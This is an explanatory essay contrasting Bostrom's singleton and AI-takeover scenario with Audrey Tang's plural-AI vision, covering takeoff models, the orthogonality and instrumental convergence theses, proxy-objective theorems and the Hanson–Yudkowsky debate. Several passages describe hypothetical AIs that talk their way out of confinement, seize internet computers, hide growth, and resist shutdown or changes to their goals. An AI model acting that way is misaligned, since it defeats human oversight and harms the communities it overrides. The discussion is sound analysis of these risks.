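# Singleton or plural future: would superintelligence make human community irrelevant?

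## The two futures and three meanings of "irrelevant"

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that would greatly outperform humans in nearly every domain. Philosophers and AI researchers have argued since the 1990s about what would happen to human societies if someone built one. Some expect a single dominant system or authority to emerge, after which the wishes of families, towns, congregations and nations would no longer shape events. Others respond that intelligence already exists in networks of human relationships, and that people can and should build AI into those networks.

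Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who worked at Oxford for many years, supplied much of the vocabulary for discussing a single dominant power. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister (2016 to 2024) and now its cyber ambassador, argues for building AI into existing communities. They sometimes use the same word differently, so the terms need careful definition.

### Superintelligence, self-improvement and optimisers

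Bostrom (1997), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including general wisdom and social skills. He left open whether it would be conscious and whether it would be a digital computer, a set of networked computers, cultured brain tissue or something else. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can achieve things that no individual can, they perform worse than a single human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

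Tang uses the word "superintelligence" differently. In a July 2026 interview in the public speech archive SayIt, Tang said that "we the people are truly the superintelligence", and read AGI, usually short for "artificial general intelligence", as "augmented group intelligence", meaning human communities with AI to help them translate and deliberate. This is not a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, used the word in something close to Bostrom's sense when he announced in November 2026 that superintelligence was arriving. Raj (2026) reported in *Superintelligence is arriving* that Wang thought the remaining obstacles to surpassing humanity in every field were specialist know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. This is an executive's forecast, and it does not contradict Tang, because the two mean different things by "superintelligence".

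Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps build better AI systems, and each improved system speeds up the next improvement. In an extreme version described by Bostrom, a "seed AI" creates a smarter version of itself, which creates a smarter one still, and each cycle is shorter than the last, so that superintelligence arrives within weeks or even hours. In June 2026, *When AI builds itself*, by the AI company Anthropic, defined the term by autonomy instead of speed, reserving it for a system that can design and develop its own successor without human help. The company wrote that "we are not there yet" and that the step was not inevitable. Its model Claude had by then written more than 80% of the code that the company merged, but people still chose which problems to work on and which results to trust.

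Current practice comes fairly close to the line. In SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang describes how OpenAI's large model GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller one, Luna (post-training is the tuning that follows a model's initial training). Researchers gave Sol fairly brief instructions, and it then chose the training configuration, allocated the processors, launched the run and checked it. This did not close the loop, since a small model usually remains weaker than the large model that trained it. Tang said people's real worry is a large model that trains an even larger one.

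An optimiser is a system that selects actions by how much they raise some measured objective. It need not be especially clever. In the July interview on SayIt, Tang gives the example of the software that places advertisements on social media. Scammers paid more than ordinary small businesses, and their advertisements drew more engagement, so an algorithm built to raise profit and engagement showed people more fraud, although nobody had asked for it. A superintelligent optimiser could have the same gap between what it measures and what people want, with far more power.

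These three ideas do not imply one another, and none of them implies a single ruler. Bostrom allowed that the transition to superintelligence might be gradual and "multi-polar". The argument that a self-improving AI would come to dominate the world needs the further premise that some system gains what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination.

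### What a singleton is

In set theory, a singleton is a set with exactly one member. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, gave the name to a world order in which one agency, with nobody above it, takes the highest decisions. Such an agency would have at least two powers:

1. it can stop anyone, inside its territory or outside, from endangering its survival or its position at the top; and
2. it can effectively decide the main matters in the area it rules, such as who pays what tax and who holds which land.

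Whether something counts as a singleton depends on the size of the domain considered. A world government would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within its reach, but several singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart ever to affect one another.

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers, and a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart. His most abstract example has no ruler, only a moral code that tells its followers to give one another preferential treatment. Once enough people have accepted the code and can monitor one another well enough, the holdouts gain by joining, and the code may spread to everyone. Bostrom counts the result as a singleton if the code is prescriptive enough to coordinate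 behaviour across world society. All these arrangements can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, that no party can end alone.

A singleton need not be monolithic. Before he had settled on a definition, Bostrom (1998) wrote in a November email that the concept does not imply "unity of mind", and that a singleton might have the goal of letting humans pursue their own goals free from coercion. He later compared it to a liberal democratic state, which contains many people with different aims. The inhabitants of a singleton, or their elected representatives, could decide what it does. A superintelligent machine in this role might be almost undetectable in daily life. It could guarantee security, perform a few other minimal tasks of government and otherwise leave people alone.

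The concept is so broad that predicting a singleton tells us little about how people would live under it. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that Earth-originating intelligent life would eventually form one. He pointed to the historical movement from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. That trend, if it continues, is at least as good evidence for a world federation as for a ruling machine.

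Under this definition, voters in a democratic world republic could replace their government, but no region could leave and become a rival power. Bostrom added that a singleton might be stable forever if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges. This danger is usually called lock-in, meaning that some ruler or set of values can no longer be displaced.

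### "The plurality is here"

Tang's alternative goes back to the job description that Tang wrote, at the cabinet's request, as Taiwan's first digital minister in 2016. The description is a short poem built on a pun. Tang has explained that in Taiwan *shuwei* means both "digital" and "plural", so a digital minister is also a minister for plurality.

University of Oxford's *Ambassador Audrey Tang* gives the poem's full text. Each of the first four lines replaces a technical phrase with one about people: the "internet of things" becomes an internet of beings, virtual reality a shared reality, machine learning collaborative learning, and user experience human experience. In the closing lines, Tang asks anyone who is told that the singularity is near to keep in mind that "the PLURALITY is here". The singularity here means the point at which self-improving machines are no longer under human control.

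Ten years later, in the July 2026 interview on SayIt, Tang called the singularity "definitely nearer" and shared some of the worry about self-improvement, but denied that it was the only possible path. Tang summarised Bostrom's scenario as one in which people train an AI apart from humanity, its goals come to differ from theirs, and it builds ever more capable successors to pursue those goals. Tang described Plurality as the opposite: "Instead of one single optimizing agent, we start in the middle of things." It starts with communities as they already exist, with their differences intact. Developers would then train systems of limited scope to find agreement across communities, aiming for healthy relations between them rather than maximising an abstract metric. Plurality, with a capital P, is also the name of the programme that Tang, the economist Glen Weyl and others pursue for technology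 that helps people cooperate across their differences.

Tang imagines some eight million small AI systems, which Tang calls kami, each tuned to the values of its own group. They would communicate with one another and have "no singleton above all of them". Tang models this on the Internet, which has no single value of its own. Its shared design rule, the end-to-end principle, lets people with different values connect and develop new protocols together.

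Tang's position is only partly opposed to Bostrom's. Tang argues against one kind of singleton, the machine that maximises a metric, and a democratic world republic is nothing like that. Tang's network would also need some rule that all eight million systems observe. If such a rule became self-enforcing and prescriptive enough, it would count as a singleton on Bostrom's definition, as the moral code does. The end-to-end principle is far too permissive for that, but such a permissive rule leaves open what would stop one member of the network from overpowering the others.

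Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction author, defines a singleton more narrowly than Bostrom, whose definition includes governments and alliances. Naam (2026), in *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, contrasts a "Singleton", one ultra-powerful AI built by the most trustworthy people, who also happen to get there first, with a "Plural" world in which almost everyone has access to powerful models. He prefers the plural world because over-concentration of power helped cause some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, whereas the fear of runaway AI rests, in his view, largely on thought experiments. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, said he would reconsider if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction.

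One of Naam's readers, Rod Deyo, replied under the July essay that diversity is not automatically good, and asked people to imagine a world with a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. This is a fair objection to judging a future by how many AI models it has. Many powerful AI systems may be better than one, but their number alone does not determine who directs them or for whose benefit. A multipolar world, with several independent top-level powers, human or artificial, is therefore not necessarily a plural future. In a plural future, many human communities, aided by AI, keep real power over what happens to them.

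### Three ways for a community to become irrelevant

People who fear that AI will make human communities irrelevant may have any of three things in mind:

- Communities lose influence over events. Speakers of a regional dialect whom Apple's assistant Siri misunderstands can complain, but they cannot change the program.
- Communities are no longer needed to get things done. An engineer who used to ask a colleague for help with a script now asks Claude.
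- Belonging to a community loses its worth to its members. Someone who confides in a chatbot every evening no longer cares to see old friends.

The Siri example comes from Tang, who consulted for Apple on the assistant between 2010 and 2016. In the July interview on SayIt, Tang recalled that people at Apple cared deeply about whether a grandmother in Taipei could use Siri comfortably. But their concern gave her no influence over the program. Apple alone controlled it, so she could not ask anyone to maintain a modified copy that understood her accent.

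An employee quoted by Anthropic said that small requests for help between colleagues used to create "a little debt, a little mutual awareness". Asking Claude is faster and creates no debt, but the employee regarded each such exchange as "a lost bid for human collaboration". This is one person's impression of one unusual workplace, though it suggests how people who no longer need each other's help might come to value each other's company less.

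That outcome is not inevitable. Tang's father, a journalist for more than three decades, began talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o after a health scare in 2026 and found the habit hard to break. He then asked himself who benefited from it, and concluded that his health, his sleep and his relationship with his family did not. He still valued belonging, which helped him recognise the problem.

Influence, usefulness and worth can each survive without the others. Pensioners vote although no employer depends on them. A dictatorship may rely heavily on the labour of people who have no say in it. Choirs still meet even though recordings are everywhere. The most important connection between the three is that usefulness gives people influence, since workers whom nobody needs cannot strike. Anthropic concedes that it is hard to predict what an economy would look like if human labour stopped being competitive.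 It also says that more intelligence cannot bring elections forward from the date a constitution sets, and "can't turn a stranger into an old friend in a weekend". The point about friendship seems secure, but the one about elections holds only while those in power obey the constitution.

### One power or many, with or without community

How many powers stand at the top is one question, and whether human communities keep their influence is another. Together they give four cases.

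| | Communities keep influence | Communities lose influence |
|---|---|---|
| **One power at the top** | A democratic world republic whose inhabitants decide its goals | A world dictatorship, or a self-improving AI that maximises a single metric |
| **Many powers at the top** | Tang's network of communities, each with its own AI system and none above the rest | Rival powers in such fierce competition that none can afford to put a way of life before output |

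The case of many powers without community is perhaps the least familiar. In Bostrom's scenario, one power gives up some economic output to protect activities that its people value for their own sake. Rivals that care only about output outgrow it. In the long run it becomes marginal, disappears or abandons the policy, and it may abandon the policy early if it foresees this outcome. Communities lose the power to choose how they live, even without a singleton or a conquest. Bostrom did not claim to know that this would happen by default. His argument also assumes that protecting these activities reduces output and that nothing restrains the competition.

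The unobtrusive machine that only guards background conditions is harder to place in the table. Communities under it could run their own schools, courts and festivals. But unless they could also revise the machine's goals, they would be in roughly the same position as the grandmother in Taipei with Siri. They might be treated well, but they would be unable to steer it. Whether such a world belongs in the left-hand column depends on whether its inhabitants can revise those goals, and the machine's benevolence alone would not give them that power.

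A plural world can also become a singleton. Bostrom considered a general war in which many agents fought over resources in shifting alliances, and some found a way to commit permanently to one side. The winning coalition would in effect be a singleton. Agents who had made a favourable deal with it before its victory, including some who cared about more than output, might then have their security guaranteed for ever. He judged this a wasteful and risky way to reach a singleton, and thought it better to create one directly.

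## Bostrom's scenario: a self-improving AI that takes control

In Bostrom's best-known scenario, a singleton arises when an AI improves itself until nobody can oppose it, rather than through a treaty or a war. The AI then pursues a goal in which people have no place. Three authors developed the argument for this scenario over about half a century.

### From Good to Bostrom

I. J. Good was a British statistician who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing. Good (1966) began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. He defined this as a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence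 explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it would probably arrive before the end of the twentieth century.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, accepted the idea of an intelligence explosion but doubted that the resulting machine would be docile. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He did not expect physical confinement to work. A mind running a million times faster than its keepers would have about 2,700 years to think for each day that passed for them, and could eventually give them "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. He also distrusted built-in rules, because a machine bound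 by rules strict enough to be safe would be less able than unrestricted machines, which competition would favour. He expected bans to fail too, because a country that forbade an advance would only let someone else have it first. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, a book of 2014, added an account of how such a machine would gain power and what it might do with it. He compared humanity's future position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. The full argument runs roughly as follows:

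1. Someone builds an AI that is about as capable as people, including at designing AI, and it starts to improve itself.
2. It improves so fast that it passes from human level to superintelligence before others can respond.
3. This gives it a decisive strategic advantage.
4. It uses the advantage to stop all rivals, and becomes a singleton.
5. Its final goal gives no weight to people.
6. Human communities therefore lose all influence over what happens, and may not survive.

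Someone can accept the steps about power and reject the one about the goal, or the reverse.

### The takeoff equation

Bostrom's model of the explosion has two quantities. Optimisation power is the effort that people and machines put into making a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve by such effort. The model is:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance, or dI/dt = O/R

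*Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, describes Bostrom's three types of takeoff. A slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely but could not rule out a slow one. He expected optimisation power, the effort applied to improving the system, to rise because a human-level AI would attract money and researchers. It would rise more steeply after "crossover", when the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. Recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, might fall at the same time because the developers found the last missing insight, the AI quickly read the whole internet, or its owners bought it far more hardware.

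A small calculation shows how much depends on recalcitrance. Suppose the AI alone works on improving itself, so O equals I, and I starts at 1, with time measured in years.

- If recalcitrance stays at 10, then dI/dt = I/10. Intelligence grows exponentially and doubles about every 6.9 years.
- If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that R = 10/I, then dI/dt = I²/10. The solution is I = 10/(10 − t). The first doubling takes five years, the next two and a half, the next one and a quarter, and intelligence becomes infinite at year 10.
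- If recalcitrance rises with intelligence, so that R = 10 × I, then dI/dt = 1/10. Intelligence grows along a straight line.

| Year | Rising recalcitrance | Constant recalcitrance | Falling recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 100 |

The exponential case is less dramatic than it sounds. Doubling every 6.9 years means growing about 10% a year, roughly the rate China's economy sustained for three decades after 1978. China's growth changed the world, but other countries had time to respond.

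The infinite value at year 10 is a sign that the equation has stopped describing anything real. Long before then, the AI would have to wait for chip factories, power stations and the results of experiments, and its growth would slow. This does not refute the argument, because growth might slow at one and a half times human level or only at a hundred times. It is impossible to tell which from the equation, since Bostrom gave no units for its terms.

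In *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), Sebastian Benthall, then at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that an AI's self-improvement would slow early. He took prediction as a central part of intelligence and asked how a program could get better at it. It can calculate more accurately until its calculations are perfect, and faster until it reaches the limit of its hardware. It cannot intelligently improve the assumptions it starts with, because by definition they do not come from evidence. That leaves better data, which it has to get from the outside world. If each new gain in hardware or data is harder to achieve than the last, recalcitrance rises with intelligence. How much this slows growth depends on how steeply recalcitrance rises. In Benthall's model it rises linearly, and growth never exceeds a fixed rate, much as in the "rising recalcitrance" column of the table.

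This is a good argument against the idea that a program could become superintelligent by rewriting itself in isolation. It is much weaker against an AI whose owners keep buying it chips and running experiments for it. Benthall did not claim that the argument was decisive. He was wrong to write that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance. According to the guide, Bostrom expects diminishing returns from better diet, drugs and eventually computer emulations of the brain.

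The guide's author did not find Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff convincing either. One problem is that crossover may be a long way off. To reach it, a project has to produce most of what it needs. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster and its staff spend about 0.5% of their working time searching. They save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives only very slightly sooner. Claude does a large share of Anthropic's coding, but this does not show that the company has reached crossover, since people still direct the work and other firms supply the chips and electricity.

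A commenter in the same discussion asked why an AI wouldn't already have read most of the internet, or already be using a lot of hardware, by the time it reached human level. This objection has held up well. Developers trained language models on much of the public web years before any of them could do most human work, so the sudden gain Bostrom imagined from reading it is no longer available.

### Why a fast takeoff might not leave one power

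The third step of the argument is that a fast takeoff would give one project a decisive strategic advantage. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* identifies the fast takeoff as Bostrom's main reason for expecting this advantage, so doubts about the takeoff's speed also weaken the case for the advantage. Even if the takeoff is fast, a second project may be close behind.

The value of a head start depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose two projects follow the same curve, one a year behind the other. With constant recalcitrance in the example above, the leader is always about 11% more intelligent than the follower. With rising recalcitrance, the follower gradually closes the gap. With falling recalcitrance, the leader is 20% more intelligent than the follower at year 5 and about eleven times as intelligent at year 9.9.

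The rate of growth matters too. If intelligence doubled every month, steady exponential growth with no explosion would put the leader about 4,000 times ahead of a rival one year behind, but less than 20% ahead of a rival one week behind. A fast takeoff therefore produces a single leader only when the lag between projects is long compared with the doubling time. Spies, departing employees and published research all shorten the lag. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in 2019 that even a "soft", or gradual, takeoff can lead to a decisive strategic advantage. If he is right, a slow takeoff does not guarantee multiple powers either.

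To take control, the AI must also turn its lead in intelligence into a lead in power. The reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that such an advantage is relative to the situation, so a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Good's machine had to outperform any one person, whereas Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) described an intelligence explosion as leading to systems that far surpass "biological humanity as a whole". A machine that meets only Good's standard would face billions of people, with their armies, companies and courts, and probably with AI systems of their own.

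Philip Paquette (2020), in *A Road Map to Strong Intelligence*, objected to the idea of a single leading agent. He argued that people would have to teach an AI the meaning of words before it could read, which would take at least a year, and that reading every book would take at least another. He expected groups of agents to teach later groups. Language models have since learned to use words largely from text, without the teaching he thought necessary. His claim that there would be many agents is stronger, since companies run many copies of each model at once. However, a million copies with the same goal might act together and count as one agent in Bostrom's sense.

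Vinge did not assume that a single machine would lead. He thought that large computer networks and their users might "wake up" together, or that people might become superhumanly intelligent through close links to computers. He suspected that this would be easier than building a superhuman AI from scratch, and he saw the beginnings of it in the "group mind" of Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. But he warned that in politics the same tools would enforce the power of whoever made the rules. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed at length on a separate question, how concentrated AI progress has been in practice.

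### Intelligence and goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave two theses that make it unsafe to assume a superintelligence would be wise enough to care about people. One, the orthogonality thesis, holds, with some caveats, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning one pursued for its own sake. Chess programs range from beginner to far above world-champion strength, but all have the same goal. Similarly, an extremely intelligent machine could have making paperclips as its only goal.

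Some philosophers reply that a superintelligence would discover moral truths, if there are any. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can grant this and still deny that the machine would act on them, much as a person can know that smoking is harmful and not care. But the thesis only concerns which minds are possible, not which ones companies are likely to build, so paperclip maximisers may be possible but rare.

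According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means. Bostrom lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. An AI whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible would stop calculating if someone switched it off, calculate fewer digits if someone gave it another goal, and calculate more if it had more computers. Even without any ill will, it would therefore treat townspeople who asked to change its goal as an obstacle, and the farmland around their town as a possible site for a data centre.

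The thesis applies to agents that have open-ended goals and plan far ahead. It applies less to a program that translates a letter and then stops, because resources such as farmland would help little with that task.

An AI might also come to treat a means as its goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a simple world in which an agent can either stay at an instrumental goal or move on to the terminal goal, which its designers want. Reaching the terminal goal gives a large reward, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can earn that reward again. Suppose the designers also give some reward for the instrumental goal, because reaching it is a sign of progress. By staying there, the agent can earn on average a twentieth of the terminal reward, which is more than it would average by pursuing the terminal goal, so it never leaves. The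 example is artificial, but it suggests how a system that earned a little reward for gaining money or influence might end up pursuing nothing else.

### What happens to a value that nobody rewarded

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows how a company could unintentionally build a machine that ignores people, by leaving some of what they care about out of its objective.

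The model has one human and one robot. The state of the world consists of L attributes, and the human always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one means less of another. The human cannot list every attribute, and so gives the robot a "proxy" objective that includes only J of them, where J is smaller than L. The robot then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go.

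Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level. The proof is that if a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy, so the process could not yet have settled down.

In a simple example, a town has 100 units of resources to divide between output and shared life, such as clubs, festivals and time with neighbours. Its wellbeing is the square root of the units spent on output plus the square root of the units spent on shared life, so each extra unit of either adds less than the last. The town starts with 10 units for output and 90 for shared life, for a wellbeing of 12.6. The town then gives an AI control over the division and rewards the AI only for output.

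Everyone gains at first, so for most of the first half of the process the town has good reason to think the arrangement is working. Wellbeing peaks at 14.1, when the division reaches 50/50. But the AI keeps shifting the division because its reward still rises with output. Wellbeing falls back to 12.6 at 90/10 and to 10 at 100/0, when shared life has gone.

The loss here is limited because the town can survive without shared life. If the missing good were food, the town would starve. The main theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell says when a loss of this kind can be as large as one likes. Pick any level of utility, however low. Optimising an incomplete proxy will eventually bring the human's utility down to that level or below it, given two conditions:

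- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (In mathematical terms, the set of feasible states with a utility of at least u is compact for every u.)
- At least one of the missing attributes can fall low enough to do that much damage.

If the compactness condition fails, the guarantee fails too, and there is some proxy that the robot can push to its limit while the human's utility keeps returning to an acceptable level. The condition on minimum levels matters just as much in practice. If a law reserved 25 of the town's units for shared life, the AI would stop at 75 and 25, and wellbeing would be 13.7, higher than at the start.

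Their own example is closer to present technology. A website's designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and community wellbeing is extremely hard to measure, so the designers reward revenue and engagement. Total utility rises for a while, levels off and then falls quickly. The same happens with any other pair of the four. This is a calculated illustration, not data from a real site, but it has the same structure as Tang's account of the algorithm that spread fraudulent advertisements.

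The model also suggests two remedies. One is to require the robot to leave every unmentioned attribute exactly as it was, so that any gain in the proxy would be a real gain. This is very hard to arrange because the unmentioned attributes are many and largely unknown. The other is to keep changing the objective, at each stage rewarding whatever would bring people the most extra utility for the resources it uses. In the example, the town should reward output until the division reaches 50 and 50, then stop rewarding output alone.

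The second remedy works only if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and does not interfere with their ability to change its objective. Bostrom's scenario breaks the last two conditions. A takeoff that lasted days would leave no time for a community to deliberate, and an AI that protected its existing goal would resist attempts to change it. The model equally supports his fear about a fixed objective and the view that communities should keep control of the objective. It leaves out disagreement among people because it includes only one human.

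### Systems that settle for good enough

The theorem assumes that the robot optimises to the very end. Many agents instead take the first option that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called "satisficing". If the town had asked its AI to raise output to 50 units and then stop, it would have reached the best possible division. On this view, the danger comes from one particular way of designing AI, which designers can avoid.

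The usual reply is that buyers will still want systems that maximise. An investment fund whose AI stops at a decent return will lose clients to a fund whose AI keeps going. Vinge made much the same argument about built-in rules. An AI with a fixed target can also still have something to maximise. If it must produce at least 50 units with as much certainty as possible, it can always use more resources to guard against failure.

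The reply is right about the commercial pressure but overstates what buyers want. The fund also wants to obey the law, keep its licence and know what its software will do next. And "the highest return on this portfolio by December" is a much more limited goal than the highest return by any means for ever. But satisficing protects the world only if nearly everyone adopts it. One builder of an open-ended maximiser could undo that protection, at least if the earlier steps about speed and dominance hold.

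### Why a single power might not be indifferent

A singleton AI could have goals that people would endorse. In an earlier note, Bostrom wrote that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and that a good one might deliberately maintain a variety of societies within it. Deciding whose values it should follow is a hard problem, for which Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition. The choice would matter more than the choice of a national constitution, because people under a bad singleton, unlike those in a bad state, could not emigrate or point to a better example abroad, and no other state could overtake it.

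Communities could also lose their influence under a ruler who is not indifferent to them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research organisation Forethought, lists "human takeover" by whoever controls superintelligence as a risk separate from takeover by AI. A dictator with an obedient superintelligence might care a great deal about people, as subjects or admirers, and still give them no say.

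Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, restated the argument in their September 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. They attribute the indifferent goal to the way AI is trained rather than to an omitted value. Engineers adjust billions of numbers in a modern AI until it behaves well, without writing its objective themselves or knowing what goals it has acquired. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected human ancestors for having descendants and produced people who like sweet food so much that they invented sweeteners with no calories. An AI's goals could depart from its training just as strangely once it had the power to pursue them.

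This version depends less on a sudden intelligence explosion and hardly at all on a single winner, since several indifferent superintelligences would be as deadly as one. Its proponents therefore think that having the right company win the race would not make people safe, and they call for an international halt.

The comparison with evolution is only partly apt. Evolution had no foresight, whereas developers can test a model, find that it has gone wrong and train it again. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that tests on a system too weak to escape do not show what it would do once it could, and that people would get no second attempt. This is a serious problem, but it does not justify their near-certainty. Good behaviour in one model is some evidence of how a slightly stronger one would behave, but much weaker evidence if the next model is far stronger. So the speed of the takeoff still matters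 to their argument, even though the argument does not require an intelligence explosion.

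## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate: one project or a whole economy

A fast takeoff leads to a single ruler only if one project gets far ahead of all the others. In late 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a long series of posts on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared, arguing about whether this would happen. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects the posts and a transcript of a debate they held in person in 2011. "Foom", a sound effect for a sudden burst, was Yudkowsky's word for an AI that rapidly improves itself.

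Both men expected AI to change the world much faster than the Industrial Revolution did. Yudkowsky thought the change would happen inside one project, which could then take over. Hanson thought it would happen across a whole economy of firms that trade with and copy one another.

### A loop inside one project

In December 2008, Yudkowsky explained in *Hard Takeoff* why he expected a break with the past. He compared self-improvement to reinvesting the interest on a bond. An owner who spends the interest receives the same amount every year, but one who uses it to buy more bonds receives a growing amount. In the past, human brains improved technology while staying much the same themselves. An AI that rewrote its own way of thinking could use each improvement to make further ones, like the owner who buys more bonds.

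He thought such a loop would either stall or accelerate rapidly. It would proceed at a pace people could follow only if returns diminished at exactly the right rate, which he considered unlikely.

A commenter replied that this was a false choice, because the growth rate m in Yudkowsky's own equation for the reinvested bond, dy/dt = my, can be low enough to leave people plenty of time to react. The commenter was right about that equation. Yudkowsky's case is stronger if each improvement also raises the growth rate, but even then the early stages could take decades.

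Yudkowsky gave other reasons to expect a jump. Suppose an AI runs on a thousand processors and would need fifty years to make a certain set of improvements to itself. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents many more, and has 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if this makes it only ten times faster at improving itself, the fifty years become five. Every later improvement also runs on all the new machines. He compared this to adding uranium to a pile until the chain reaction sustains itself.

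Yudkowsky expected the largest jump when an AI understood the theory of AI as well as researchers do and could rewrite both the standard textbook and its own code. At that point it could replace the people who had been improving it.

Yudkowsky also doubted that many minds working together could match one large mind. He argued that four chimpanzees do not equal one human, although a human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's. Similarly, a thousand scientists who have collectively read all the papers in a field and talk to one another cannot connect the papers' contents as directly as one scientist who has read them all. This seriously challenges the idea that a network of communities could keep up with a superintelligence, but it rests on analogy. Yudkowsky criticized admirers of groups for never comparing a hundred people with one mind fifty times the size of a human's,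 but he had not made that comparison either.

Another commenter, luzr, objected that the code of a working AI would probably be fairly short and already well optimised. The mind would consist mostly of learned numbers, as in a neural network, and the AI might understand these no better than people understand their own neurons. Language models turned out much like this. An AI can still help to build a better one, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it post-trained Luna, but it has to run training on many chips, which is slower and harder to hide than editing a program.

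### Growth across an economy

Hanson started from economic history. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum the same year, he divided the human past into long periods of steady growth separated by sudden increases in the growth rate.

| Period | What grew | Approximate doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | Population | 250,000 years |
| Farming | Population and output | 900 years |
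| Industry | World output | 15 years |
| Possible next period | World output | A week to a month |

Farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 60 times as fast as farming. Hanson assumed that the next increase would be similar. Even on that assumption, his last figure is too short, since 15 years divided by 60 is three months, and 15 years divided by 250 is about three weeks. He thought that if the change came as gradually as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear signs, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that.

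*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 2000) had fitted these periods to estimates of world output over two million years, and claimed only that they "weakly" suggested a new period within the next century. Caution was appropriate because there have been so few transitions. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson called the data on foragers and early farmers "pretty poor".

Hanson expected broad growth because he thought complex things improve through many small changes. A tractor has thousands of parts, so a much better version of one part usually makes the tractor only slightly better. Most such improvements come from the people who build and use a thing rather than from research laboratories. An economy has more parts than any tractor, so Hanson expected it to improve even more smoothly. He thought only an innovation that affected nearly every part of the economy could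 raise its growth rate, and that a cheap replacement for human labour would be such an innovation.

Hanson expected this replacement to be the brain emulation, a computer model made by scanning a particular person's brain in fine detail. The first copy might cost millions of dollars and the millionth only thousands. Firms could make new workers far faster than parents and schools can, and the workers would get cheaper as computers did. Growth would speed up even if no emulation ever became more intelligent than the person it copied, so Hanson's explosion does not require recursive self-improvement.

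Hanson restated the disagreement some years later in *Foom Debate, Again*. He described Yudkowsky's scenario as one in which "a small project machine in a basement" could take over the world after perhaps a weekend of growth. Many new factors have affected growth over the last few million years, he wrote, but overall growth has jumped only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He thought all three jumps came mainly from better ways of sharing innovations, and that the gains were spread more evenly each time. For example, Britain industrialised first, but other countries copied its methods and some overtook it.

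Hanson also compared Yudkowsky's forecast to a start-up's business plan. A founder can invent many models of future sales, find that sales explode in half of them, and tell investors that the company has a good chance of making billions. Investors know that very few companies do. Yudkowsky answered that some companies, such as Microsoft and Google, did grow that way. He added that poor incentives, taxes and the difficulty of managing large organisations slow economies down but might not slow a single mind. Hanson agreed that explosions happen, but said that being able to model one is little evidence that it will happen.

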